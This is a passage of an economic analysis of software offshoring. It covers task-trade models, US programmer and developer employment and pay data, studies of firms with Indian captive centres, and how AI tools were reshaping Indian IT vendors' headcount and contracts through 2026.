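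US Department of Education figures show the fall and recovery a few years late because they count degrees. American universities awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2004 and about 38,000 in 2009. By 2016 the number had passed its earlier peak. Students were hearing bad news about both offshoring and the crashes, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall. But most of the 2009 graduates chose their subject around 2005, when, according to Vardi, American IT employment and pay had fully recovered, so students who avoided computing that year were reacting to a job market that had already changed.

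### A model of which tasks move

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, modeled how cheaper foreign work would affect the workers who kept their jobs, a question Forrester and Blinder did not address. The model first covers low-skilled workers and then extends to skilled ones, such as programmers.

In the model, making a product takes a large number of small tasks, each needing the same amount of labour at home. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg number the tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to do abroad. Task 0 is the easiest to move, and task 0.3 is harder to move than 30 per cent of the others. The model uses these symbols:

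- *i* is the number of a task.
- *w* is the hourly wage at home, and *w*\* is the hourly wage abroad.
- *t*(*i*) measures how much foreign labour task *i* needs for each hour it would take at home. It rises with *i*.
- *β* is the general difficulty of working at a distance. It falls when, for example, telephone calls get cheaper. Task *i* takes *β* × *t*(*i*) hours abroad for every hour at home.
- *I* is the last task that moves, and so also the share of tasks done abroad.

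A task that would take an hour at home costs *w* there and *β* × *t*(*i*) × *w*\* abroad. The company moves the task if the second amount is smaller. It therefore keeps moving tasks, starting with the easiest, until it reaches one that costs the same in both places:

*w* = *β* × *t*(*I*) × *w*\*

The cost of all the tasks together, as a fraction of their cost if everything stayed at home, is then

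1 − *I* + *T*(*I*) / *t*(*I*)

where *T*(*I*) is the total of *t*(*i*) over all the tasks that moved. The tasks still done at home account for 1 − *I*. Those done abroad cost *w*\* × *β* × *T*(*I*), and because the first equation makes *w*\* × *β* equal to *w* / *t*(*I*), their cost as a fraction of the home wage is *T*(*I*) / *t*(*I*).

Suppose that programmers cost $60 an hour at home and $10 abroad, and that *β* is 1.

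| Tasks | Hours abroad per hour at home | Cost abroad of an hour's work at home |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% | 1.5 | $15 |
| Next 10% | 2.5 | $25 |
| Next 10% | 5 | $50 |
| Next 10% | 8 | $80 |

The remaining 60 per cent of tasks are harder still. Moving a task saves money if it takes fewer than six hours abroad for each hour at home, so the first three groups move and the others stay. *I* is then 0.3 and *t*(*I*) is 6. *T*(*I*) is 0.1 × (1.5 + 2.5 + 5), or 0.9, and the cost factor is 1 − 0.3 + 0.9/6, or 0.85. The three groups now cost an average of $30 for each hour of work they took at home, half the original cost, so moving 30 per cent of its tasks saves the company 15 per cent overall.

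### How much more software people would have to buy

Each program now needs only 70 per cent as many hours of work at home, so to keep all its programmers busy the company has to produce 1/0.7 times as much software, or 43 per cent more. If it cuts its price by the full 15 per cent, its sales depend on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. A 15 per cent cut equals about sixteen successive cuts of 1 per cent. For purchases to end up 43 per cent higher, they have to rise by about 2.2 per cent with each cut, which means the elasticity has to be about 2.2.

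The table shows what happens to a company with 100 programmers at home.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in output | Programmers needed at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 70 |
| 0.5 | +8% | 76 |
| 1 | +18% | 82 |
| 2 | +38% | 97 |
| 2.2 | +43% | 100 |
| 3 | +63% | 114 |

So with an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same amount as before, but the company needs 18 fewer programmers at home.

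A further improvement in communications can help the programmers who remain. If *β* falls from 1 to 0.8, the tasks already abroad cost $24 an hour instead of $30. The next group would cost $64, so it still stays at home. The cost factor drops to 0.82, and an elasticity of 1.8 is now enough to keep all 100 programmers. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg emphasise that the gain comes from tasks that had already moved, because a company saves almost nothing on a task that is barely worth moving. So there is no gain when no tasks are abroad, and it can become large when many are.

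This example makes three simplifying assumptions, two of which may make offshoring look better for programmers at home than it is. The first is that labour is the only cost, but a software company also pays for offices, computers and salespeople. If programmers' pay were half of all costs, the same offshoring would lower the total by only 7.5 per cent, and demand would need an elasticity of about 4.6 to keep everyone employed. The second is that prices fall by as much as costs. If a company kept half of the saving as profit, its price would also fall by only 7.5 per cent, and the elasticity needed would be the same.

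The third assumption is that wages stay fixed. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, wages instead adjust until everyone has a job, so offshoring cannot cause lasting unemployment. Moving 30 per cent of the tasks has the same effect as increasing the supply of workers by 43 per cent, which can push wages down, while the cost saving pushes them up. In a small country that sells at fixed world prices, only the cost saving affects wages, and a cost factor of 0.85 would make them 18 per cent higher than without offshoring. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg intended that case as a teaching device. In a large country, the price of whatever uses the most of this labour would tend to fall, cancelling some or all of the wage gain.

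The model also treats workers with the same level of skill as interchangeable, so a programmer whose testing work moves to Bangalore can start designing systems the next day. In a real company, the tasks that move may be those given to new graduates, while the tasks that stay require ten years' experience. The company could then employ as many programmers as before but have no jobs for beginners.

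## What happened to software jobs in the United States and Western Europe, 1995 to 2019

The US government counts computer programmers separately from software developers. Programmers mostly write code to someone else's design, while developers also work out what the program should do and how to build it. Blinder had scored programmers at 100 for offshorability and developers, whom the government then called software engineers, at 74. Between 2000 and 2019 the number of programmers fell by more than a third and the number of developers more than doubled.

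The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which is based on a household survey and covers full-time employees. Pay figures are medians and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Programmers | Weekly pay | Developers | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | $944 | 707,000 | $1,081 |
| 2003 | 492,000 | $1,065 | 701,000 | $1,242 |
| 2007 | 485,000 | $1,232 | 872,000 | $1,455 |
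| 2010 | 429,000 | $1,218 | 973,000 | $1,549 |
| 2015 | 450,000 | $1,438 | 1,287,000 | $1,682 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | $1,586 | 1,714,000 | $1,894 |

Over the whole period, the United States lost 264,000 programming jobs and gained just over a million developer jobs, so the two occupations together grew by 53 per cent. They were about the same size in 2000, but by 2019 there were four developers for every programmer.

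Three-quarters of the fall in the number of programmers came in the first three years, during the dot-com crash and the recession of 2001. The combined total shrank by 15 per cent between 2000 and 2003 and did not pass its 2000 level until 2008. Any comparison that starts in 2000 begins near the top of a boom. American employers had about 497,000 software engineers in 1999 and 639,000 in 2000, an increase of 29 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the next year's edition.

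### Who counts as a programmer

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also asks employers how many people they have in each occupation. The table starts with the bureau's *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and continues with later rounds of the same survey. Pay figures are annual averages.

| Year | Programmers | Average annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 530,730 | $60,970 |
| 2003 | 431,640 | $64,510 |
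| 2007 | 394,710 | $72,010 |
| 2011 | 320,100 | $76,010 |
| 2017 | 247,690 | $87,530 |

Employers reported a 53 per cent fall in programmer jobs by 2017, while the household survey showed a fall of 39 per cent. That year the household survey counted 423,000 full-time programmers, but employers reported fewer than 248,000, including part-timers, to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers must have listed many people who called themselves programmers under other job titles.

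Changes in the official list of occupations make the employers' figures harder to compare over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* counted people who programmed websites as programmers. Watson's *Implementing the 2010 Standard Occupational Classification in the Occupational Employment Statistics* (2013) explains that the government's 2010 revision renamed software engineers "software developers" and gave web developers their own category, which had 102,940 jobs in May 2012. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* drops websites from the definition of a programmer and adds that programmers work from specifications drawn up by developers or others. Some of the fall in programmer jobs between 2007 and 2011 may therefore be due to the new definitions. The 26 per cent fall between 2000 and 2007 is safer evidence because the categories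 stayed the same throughout.

During the 2010 revision of the Standard Occupational Classification, someone proposed merging programmers into the category for software developers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Docket Number 08-0524*, the committee in charge thought the industry might be heading that way, but kept programmers as a separate occupation because so many workers still used the title.

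The figures for software developers have a break in 2019, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics began counting them together with software testers and quality assurance analysts. Its survey of employers put the merged group at 1,406,870 that year. The 2018 figure of 903,160 covered only applications developers and left out both testers and systems software developers. The difference of about 500,000 therefore does not measure job growth.

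New job titles cannot explain most of the growth in developer jobs. Even if all 264,000 programmers missing from the household survey after 2000 had become "developers" doing the same work, there would still be 743,000 new developer jobs. In that case, offshoring would also have taken far fewer jobs than the fall in programmers would suggest.

### Two counts in one paper, and three hopeful forecasts

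The same confusion appears in a paper that many writers on offshoring rely on. Dossani and Kenney say in their main text that the number of American programmers fell from 570,000 in 1995 to about 450,000 in 2005, but they say in a footnote that it rose from just under 600,000 to 650,000.

The main text is closer to the official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projected employment growth in information technology occupations, 1996-2006* gives 568,000 programmers for 1996. The household survey gives 524,000 full-time programmers for 2005, and the employers' survey gives 396,020 for 2006. Both are well below 650,000. Dossani and Kenney's estimate that India supplied over 30 per cent of the programmers behind American software in 2005 holds only with the lower count. With 650,000 American programmers, the share would be about 24 per cent.

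At least three official forecasts of programming jobs were too high. In 1998 the government's forecasters expected the number of programmers to grow by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2006, to 697,000. That was slower than the growth they expected in other computer jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the difference to companies consolidating their systems, not to offshoring. According to the household survey, there were 540,000 programmers in 2006.

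The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that from 2004 to 2014 the number of programmers would grow by less than 5 per cent and the number of software engineers by over 45 per cent, according to Dossani and Kenney. In the household survey, the number of programmers fell by 15 per cent over those ten years and the number of developers rose by 51 per cent. In *Computer Programmers*, a page of its careers handbook, the bureau forecast that programming jobs would grow by 12 per cent between 2010 and 2020, from 363,100, but by 2016 there were 294,900.

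Other editions of the handbook predicted a decline. *Job Outlook for Computer Programmers*, a reprint of the text for 2016 to 2026, says this is partly because programming can be done from anywhere, so companies sometimes hire where wages are lower. People who cite the failed predictions of the 2000s usually mean the gloomy ones, but the hopeful official ones would also have misled a student who chose programming because of them. A student who trained as a developer would have done well.

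### How much of the fall offshoring could explain

Dossani and Kenney give two reasons for the decline in programmers. The first is that software tools had automated much routine programming, so each program needed less of it done by hand. The second is offshoring.

Forrester counted 102,000 IT jobs that had moved abroad by the end of 2003. In the household survey, the number of programmers had fallen by 197,000 since 2000, so offshoring would explain only about half of the fall even if all 102,000 jobs had belonged to programmers and had left after 2000. But employers reported a fall of just 99,000 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics over the same period, and on the same assumptions offshoring would explain all of it. Both shares are upper limits, because Forrester included every kind of IT job and some had left before 2000. Some of the work done abroad also replaced nobody, as at the Virginia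 firm that could not have afforded its biotech software at American prices.

The timing of the job losses suggests that the dot-com crash is more likely than offshoring to have been the main cause of the early ones, though the crash may also have pushed companies to try cheaper programmers abroad sooner. India's software exporters had about 260,000 workers in 2003, and by 2012 Infosys alone had about 150,000. If each Indian programmer had replaced an American, the worst years for American programmers should have come after 2003. But the household count of programmers fell by 29 per cent from 2000 to 2003, and by only 14 per cent from 2003 to 2019, when the number of developers rose by 145 per cent.

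These figures can also include programmers whom Indian vendors posted to American clients, so reported employment could hold steady while local programmers lost jobs to workers on temporary visas.

### Inside the companies that opened Indian offices

National job totals don't separate the effect of offshoring from those of the recession, automation and other changes in those years. Tambe and Hitt (2012), in *Now IT's Personal*, partly avoided this problem by comparing American companies that had their own offices in India with those that did not.

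No government survey recorded, company by company, who worked abroad and what the staff at home did, so Tambe and Hitt used data from two websites. In late 2006 they obtained a random sample of about a million profiles from a professional networking site. About 156,000 belonged to IT workers at some 7,500 listed American companies, and 64,000 of these workers were outside the United States. Only about 2,500 were in India, and the main results depend on them. Tambe and Hitt treated any company with at least one IT worker in India as having a captive centre. From a careers site they took the 1995 to 2006 job histories of about 500,000 American IT workers, between 10 and 15 per cent of the country's total.

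They then matched job titles to occupations and called an occupation tradable if it scored at least 92 on Blinder's index. This group included programmers and systems analysts but not software engineers.

| Share of American IT staff in tradable occupations | 1995 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a captive centre in India | 44% | 36% | down 8 points |
| Other companies | 45% | 48% | up 3 points |

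The two groups started almost level and then moved apart. Across all years combined, a gap of about 8 points remained after Tambe and Hitt controlled for each company's industry, size and sales growth, and for its staff's education and experience.

Some companies may have opened Indian offices because they were already changing their American staff for other reasons. To test this, Tambe and Hitt used two factors that affected how easily a company could offshore but had no obvious connection with its mix of IT jobs. Companies that already had accountants or call-centre staff in India could add programmers there cheaply, while companies whose staff held security clearances could not send secret work abroad. Using only the differences in offshoring that came from these two factors, they estimated a larger effect, about 13 points, with a wide margin of error. Other versions of the test gave estimates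 from 6.5 to 15 points. Among computer services companies, those that did a lot of secure work had 47 per cent of their IT staff in tradable occupations, compared with 38 per cent for the rest, as one would expect if the secure companies had been unable to move the work.

The share of IT workers who are programmers and analysts can fall while their number rises. For example, a bank with 1,000 IT workers in 1995, 44 per cent of them programmers and analysts, would have employed 440 people in those jobs. If it had 1,250 IT workers in 2006 and the share had dropped to 36 per cent, it would have employed 450. Tambe and Hitt measured the mix rather than the number of jobs so that industry-wide ups and downs would not distort the result.

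The fall also happened in few companies. In 2006 about 7 per cent of the 864 companies in the sample, or around 60, had a captive centre. They had about 3,200 IT workers each on average, against about 550 at the others, so they employed at most a third of the sample's IT workers. Across the whole sample, their 8-point fall and the 3-point rise at the other companies nearly cancel out. In the official figures, however, programmers and systems analysts fell from 53 per cent of jobs in 2001 to 43 per cent in 2006, among the six software and network occupations that Tambe and Hitt list. Either the people on the careers site differed from the national workforce, or the matching of titles to occupations missed a decline at companies without Indian offices. The comparison between the two groups of companies could still hold in either case, but the 3-point rise should not be taken as the national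 trend.

### Contractors, experience and the choice of country

Companies can let contractors go without laying off anyone, so Tambe and Hitt expected offshoring to affect contractors first. They could not identify contractors, so they used IT workers on hourly pay as a stand-in. In 2006 these workers made up about 15 per cent of IT staff at companies with Indian centres and 19 per cent at other companies. After adjusting for differences between the companies, the gap was 2.7 percentage points, or roughly a sixth of the hourly workforce at the offshoring companies. This gap is a comparison of two sets of companies in one year and does not show how many people lost work, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. An estimate of year-to-year changes pointed the same way but could have been due to chance.

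The American staff of companies with Indian centres averaged 15.4 years of experience, against 12.6 at companies without them, although this difference was also only weakly significant. One explanation is that companies stopped hiring beginners once staff in Bangalore could do the beginners' work. Another is that large multinationals attract older applicants or keep people longer, but job tenure was practically the same in both groups, which counts against the latter.

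The shift was linked to India in particular. For every 10 per cent of a company's IT staff who were in India, the tradable share at home was about 5 percentage points lower, while staff in other foreign countries made almost no difference. The link was also clearer for technical jobs sent abroad than for managers' jobs. Tambe and Hitt take this as evidence that companies were dividing tasks between countries, not merely expanding abroad.

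That makes the result hard to apply to Western Europe. British companies mostly offshored to India, so the American pattern may hold for Britain. But German and Nordic companies also used Eastern Europe, and Tambe and Hitt's group of other countries combines Poland with places where American companies went to sell products. Their finding of no effect outside India therefore doesn't show whether a new office in Kraków threatens programming jobs in Munich.

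The effect also varied by industry. The estimate was 8 points at companies that sold business services, including software and computer services, with a margin of error that included zero. The estimate for all other companies was 20 points. Tambe and Hitt suggest that a company selling software services may need its programmers in the same place as the people who deal with clients, while a bank or a manufacturer, which uses software to run some other business, could separate them more easily.

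### A test across 414 occupations

Ozimek argued that offshoring fears were overdone. He matched Blinder's scores for how easily jobs could be moved abroad to census figures for 414 occupations, then compared the scores with job growth over the decade after the forecast. Occupations that Blinder thought easy to move grew no more slowly than those he thought impossible to move. That remained true when Ozimek weighted occupations by size, left out the low-scoring ones that Blinder had not ranked, or dropped those he could match only approximately.

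People in occupations with high Blinder scores were, however, more likely to work from home in 2017, and the share who did so had grown most in those occupations. Across the whole country, it rose from 3.3 per cent in 2000 to 5.2 per cent in 2017. Ozimek concludes that Blinder was right about which jobs could be done remotely but wrong to assume they would move overseas, since companies let their American employees do them from home instead.

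Ozimek worked for Upwork, a website where companies hire remote freelancers, and his conclusion suited his employer. His employer's interest does not undermine the main result, because the job figures came from the Census Bureau. His evidence from Upwork itself is weaker. He reports that American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, but when clients hire from many countries, the leading one might have only a quarter of the hires. He also notes that foreign clients hired about as many Americans as Indians, although India has four times as many people, but most Indians were never in the market for freelance office work.

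An average over 414 occupations can also hide what happened in one of them. Programmers made up so small a part of American employment that all of them could have lost their jobs without much effect on Ozimek's result. The occupations that Tambe and Hitt list look very different in the official job counts they cite.

| Occupation | Blinder's score | Jobs, 2001 | Jobs, 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
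| Data entry clerks | 100 | 405,000 | 295,650 | −27% |
| Programmers | 100 | 501,550 | 396,020 | −21% |
| Systems analysts | 92 | 448,270 | 446,460 | 0% |
| Database administrators | 75 | 104,250 | 109,840 | +5% |
| Software engineers, systems | 74 | 261,520 | 329,060 | +26% |
| Software engineers, applications | 74 | 361,690 | 472,520 | +31% |
| Network specialists | 50 | 126,060 | 203,710 | +62% |

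Within computing, the higher an occupation's score, the worse it did. Blinder can't be credited with predicting this, because he published the scores in 2007, when he already knew which jobs had been shrinking. Data entry jobs were also disappearing for reasons that had little to do with offshoring to Manila, as customers began typing their own details into websites.

The decade that followed is a fairer test of Blinder's scores. From 2007 to 2017, the period Ozimek studied, the number of full-time programmers in the household survey fell by 13 per cent, while the number of developers rose by 65 per cent. The scores again ranked the two occupations correctly. But developers scored 74, well above the cutoff of 51 that Blinder used for his most cautious count of vulnerable jobs, and their numbers grew faster than almost anyone had expected. Blinder's higher score for programming than for software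 engineering would have helped someone choosing a career in 2007, but his inclusion of both among the endangered jobs would have misled them.

Job growth also cannot show what would have happened without offshoring. Suppose that American companies would have doubled their developers between 2007 and 2017 if all the work had stayed at home, and that offshoring held the increase to 65 per cent. Employment would still have grown strongly, but by about 305,000 fewer jobs. It is equally possible that cheap Indian coding made more American projects affordable and that growth would have been slower without it. Ozimek's comparison of easily moved jobs with other jobs avoids this problem only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without offshoring. That is doubtful for software, because smartphones and online services created so much demand for it in that decade.

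### Pay

Offshoring could have held down pay even where it took no jobs, as Blinder suspected. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household series, median pay rose by 68 per cent for programmers and 75 per cent for developers between 2000 and 2019. Consumer prices rose by about 48 per cent, so pay for both groups rose in real terms. Programmers earned 87 per cent as much as developers in 2000 and 84 per cent as much in 2019.

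Employers' figures are worse for programmers. Their average pay rose by 44 per cent between 2000 and 2017, while prices rose by about 42 per cent, so their real pay barely increased.

Average and median pay can also rise because the lowest-paid people have gone. If five programmers in an office earn $800, $900, $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200 a week, their median pay is $1,000. If the company sends the two lowest-paid jobs to Bangalore, the median rises to $1,100 without anyone getting a raise. Something like this may have happened after 2000, when the median pay of programmers rose by 13 per cent in three years while more than a quarter of their jobs disappeared. Average pay can also fall without anyone taking a cut, if employers promote their best programmers to "developer" and the remaining programmers earn less on average.

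*Offshoring and the polarization of the US labor market* examines the effect of offshoring on pay by combining data on which companies offshored from 2002 to 2008 with data on wages by occupation. In industries where offshoring increased, the pay gap widened between the best-paid quarter of workers and those in the middle, and narrowed between the middle and the lower-paid. Pay fell in occupations that consisted largely of routine tasks and rose in those that involved varied work and a lot of communication.

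The study covers American industries in general without singling out software, and its results fit the software figures loosely. A programmer who works from a finished specification is closer to the first kind of occupation, and a developer who spends half the week talking to the payments staff is closer to the second. But the pay gap between the two widened by only three percentage points in nineteen years, far less than the gap in employment did.

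## The offshore industry since 2008, and what AI is doing to it

In 2019 American companies employed fewer programmers than in 2007, while Indian vendors employed many more. The largest vendor, TCS, increased its headcount more than fivefold between 2008 and its peak in 2022. Its headcount has since fallen twice and recovered twice, and observers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

| Date | TCS employees |
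|---|---|
| March 2008 | 111,407 |
| March 2012 | 238,583 |
| March 2017 | 387,223 |
| March 2018 | 394,998 |
| March 2021 | 488,649 |
| September 2022 | 616,171 |
| March 2024 | 601,546 |
| June 2025 | 613,069 |
| December 2025 | 582,163 |
| September 2026 | 598,056 |

### Pay, graduates and captive centres

Indian pay rose quickly for most of this period. In surveys by the consultancy Aon, the average Indian pay rise was around 10 per cent in most years, against about 3 per cent in the United States. But the rupee fell from about 43 to the dollar in 2008 to about 79 in 2022, which offset much of the increase for foreign clients.

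Suppose an Indian engineer earned $10,000 in 2008 and an American one $80,000. After fourteen years of such raises, the Indian engineer would earn 3.8 times as many rupees but only about twice as many dollars, or $21,000. The American would earn $121,000. Indian pay would have risen from 12.5 to 17 per cent of American pay, but the client's saving per engineer would still have grown from $70,000 to $100,000.

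The big vendors offered new graduates roughly 300,000 rupees a year around 2010 and 360,000 in 2022, which in dollars was a fall from about $6,600 to $4,600. Graduate pay mattered because a vendor's staff formed a pyramid, with many graduates coding and testing under a few experienced leads. Graduates expected raises later, so the vendor kept its average cost down by hiring a new class every summer. That works only while the vendor is growing or many people are leaving.

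Clients also opened more captive centres. India had about a thousand in the mid-2010s. Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted more than 1,700 in the financial year 2024, with 1.9 million staff and revenue of $64.6 billion, up from $40.4 billion five years earlier. A captive centre saves the client the vendor's profit margin. It also keeps business knowledge in the company, which would have helped the German bank that Dibbern and colleagues studied.

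### The warnings of 2017

In 2016 the research firm HfS predicted that India would lose 640,000 low-skilled IT jobs to automation within five years. In February 2017 Noshir Kaka of the consultancy McKinsey told an industry conference that almost half of the workforce would become irrelevant in three or four years. Srinivas Kandula, who ran the Indian business of the French vendor Capgemini, thought most IT employees could not be retrained.

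The tools they had in mind were mostly programs that repeated steps someone had already written down, such as resetting a password, restarting a failed server or running a set of tests. These tools did take over such work, and hiring slowed. TCS added fewer than 8,000 people in the year to March 2018. But the whole industry grew from about 3.9 million people in 2017 to 5.4 million in 2023, by Nasscom's count.

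HfS also expected higher-skilled jobs to grow, and Kaka's figure covered workers whose skills would go out of date, not job losses. Vendors retrained many of these workers. As with Blinder's index, newspapers turned an estimate of exposure into a forecast of losses. The forecasters did underestimate how much new work would arrive as clients moved their systems to cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) and then rebuilt their businesses around remote customers during the pandemic.

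### The hiring boom and its correction

The five largest Indian vendors, TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, added about 273,000 people between them in the year to March 2022. That is more than one and a half times as many people as all of India's software exporters employed in 2000. Employees were changing jobs so fast that vendors hired ahead of demand. TCS took on about 100,000 graduates and Infosys 85,000.

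Then clients cut their budgets as interest rates rose, and fewer employees left, so the vendors had too many people. The five vendors' combined headcount fell by about 69,000 in the year to March 2024. Infosys hired fewer than 12,000 graduates that year, 86 per cent fewer than two years earlier.

AI explains very little of that fall. The coding assistants of early 2024 mostly suggested a few lines or a function at a time, and large companies were still testing them. Comparing vendor hiring today with hiring in 2022 therefore mixes the effect of AI with the end of an unusual boom, just as comparing American programming jobs in 2003 with those in 2000 mixes the effect of offshoring with the dot-com crash.

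### The cuts at TCS

The next fall in headcount came after AI had improved, and almost all of it was at TCS. In July 2025 TCS said it would lay off about 12,000 people, or 2 per cent of its staff. Its headcount dropped by 19,755 in the following quarter. It spent 1,135 crore rupees (about $128 million) on severance for mid-level and senior employees, according to The Week's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025).

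TCS and a union disagreed about how many of those people the company had dismissed. People Matters, an Indian magazine about personnel management, reports that TCS's head of human resources put the number at roughly 6,000 so far, while the union pointed to the whole fall of 19,755. As a rough check, the severance bill comes to $21,000 each if divided among 6,000 people and $6,500 each among 19,755. The first amount is more plausible for managers with long service. Most of the others probably resigned and TCS did not replace them, though the union argued that this was unlikely because voluntary departures had fallen.

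TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, attributed the layoffs to a skills mismatch, not productivity gains from AI, when he announced them. TCS also had less work. Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat* reports that revenue in the September 2025 quarter was 3.3 per cent lower than a year earlier after adjusting for exchange rates. Part of the fall came from the winding down of a big contract with BSNL, India's state telecoms company.

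The cuts at TCS outweighed growth elsewhere. The five vendors' combined headcount fell by 7,389 in the year to March 2026, after rising by 12,718 the year before, according to IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000*.

### Did the vendors grow or shrink in 2026?

The five then added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The table breaks down that total using the companies' own figures, as reported in that article, ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026), EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) and Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), whose headline misprints the TCS figure.

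| Change in staff, 2026 | April–June | July–September | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | +9,279 | +4,258 | +13,537 |
| HCLTech | −3,292 | +6,450 | +3,158 |
| Infosys, Wipro and Tech Mahindra | −332 | −308 | −640 |
| All five | +5,655 | +10,400 | +16,055 |

TCS accounts for 84 per cent of the increase, and it was replacing about half of the people it had lost in 2025. In the second quarter, Infosys and Tech Mahindra grew, but Wipro lost 6,716 people.

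Two other figures published in October 2026 seem to contradict this growth. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that overall IT hiring had declined by 3 per cent. But headcount can rise while hiring falls, as long as fewer people leave than join. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that headcount fell by 3 per cent in 2026, based on data from another staffing firm, Xpheno, which found that more IT and engineering staff were leaving the big companies than joining.

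The vendors' filings show that their total staff did not fall by that much. The five had about 1.54 million employees in December 2025, so a 3 per cent fall would have been 46,000 people. They lost more than 7,000 between January and March and then gained 16,055, which left them with about 8,000 more than in December.

Graduates account for much of the difference. From April to September about 24,000 joined TCS, 8,000 joined Infosys, 7,200 joined HCLTech and 1,000 joined Wipro. Total staff rose by only 16,055 despite these 40,000 graduates, so the number of other staff must have fallen by at least 24,000. Including the losses from January to March, the fall since December is at least 2 per cent. The fall in Xpheno's narrower count could plausibly reach 3 per cent, since it covers only IT and engineering staff and the vendors also employ many people in call centres and back offices.

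Sharma's account of who is leaving fits this. In application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and the first two levels of technical support, companies were laying off people with five to twelve years' experience faster than they replaced them. AI was reducing the routine work in those jobs. Meanwhile, hiring for AI, cloud, security and specialised engineering grew by about 16 per cent a year.

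So vendors in 2026 were hiring beginners and shedding mid-career staff. That does not fit well with the view of V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, who told Reuters that coding agents had ended the pyramid and the need for basic coding. But the graduate intakes are small by earlier standards. TCS planned to take 25,000 graduates in the year to March 2027, a quarter of its 2022 intake, and Infosys planned 20,000. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that the ratings firm Crisil expects little net hiring this financial year or next.

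### Less money for the same work

Prices changed faster than headcount. In the Reuters report *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026), Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of the mid-sized vendor Persistent Systems, says clients want the same work done faster and for 25 to 30 per cent less. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, describes companies renegotiating contracts before they end because AI has cut the time and number of people the work needs.

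A vendor that charges by the hour loses revenue whenever its staff work faster. This has pushed vendors towards contracts that pay for a result, such as a working system or a number of processed invoices. Suppose a vendor charges $25 an hour for a 10,000-hour job and its labour costs $17 an hour. AI tools should cut the job to 7,000 hours, and a client paying for the result demands a 25 per cent discount.

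| | Before AI | Paid by the hour, 7,000 hours | Paid for the result, 7,000 hours | Paid for the result, 8,500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $250,000 | $175,000 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| Vendor's labour | $170,000 | $119,000 | $119,000 | $144,500 |
| Left for the vendor | $80,000 | $56,000 | $68,500 | $43,000 |

If the tools work as well as hoped, the vendor does better under the new contract than the old one. If they save only half as much time as hoped, it does worse than in any other column, so the risk that the tools fall short passes from the client to the vendor.

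Some contracts go further. According to Ishwarbharath B and colleagues, HCLTech agreed to run cloud systems for the German utility E.ON free for the first year, with later payments tied to efficiency gains. Cognizant, an American company with most of its staff in India, agreed to split AI savings with the truck maker Daimler Truck. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, complained that some rivals were promising productivity gains of 70 to 80 per cent over five to seven years, enough to do the same work with a little over 40 per cent fewer people. Infosys said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense.

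Business Standard's *As AI changes pricing, IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals* (2026) confirms the shift towards payment by results. The best-known figure comes from TCS's chief executive, who told Reuters that about 80 per cent of the company's contracts in finance, human resources and other business services now depend on results. This is weak evidence about programming, because in back-office contracts like these a client can count payslips or settled claims. It is much harder for a client to check whether a new program does what the business needed.

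### Does AI bring the vendors new work?

The vendors argue that AI creates at least as much work as it removes. Companies need someone to connect AI models to old systems, clean up their data and check that the results are safe and lawful, and the vendors already know those systems. In its annual report, Infosys (2026) says it is working on AI with 90 per cent of its 200 largest clients and has more than 4,600 AI projects under way. Krithivasan says TCS has so far offset the pressure on its revenue with new work.

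The vendors' reported AI revenue supports part of this. TCS (2026) reported annualised AI revenue of $2.6 billion for the June quarter, and this rose to $3.1 billion in the September quarter. Infosys (2026) put AI at 8.2 per cent of its revenue in the June quarter, and the share rose to 10.5 per cent in the September quarter. The table shows how revenue changed once AI revenue is subtracted. The TCS figures are approximate because the company rounds its AI revenue.

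| Quarterly revenue, 2026 | TCS, June | TCS, September | Infosys, June | Infosys, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $7,604m | $7,642m | $5,082m | $5,145m |
| AI | $650m | $775m | $417m | $540m |
| Everything else | $6,954m | $6,867m | $4,665m | $4,605m |

At both companies, revenue from non-AI work fell by about 1.3 per cent in three months, a rate of about 5 per cent a year. AI revenue grew by slightly more than the rest fell, so total revenue rose by about half a per cent at TCS and 1.2 per cent at Infosys. Krithivasan's claim narrowly holds for that quarter.

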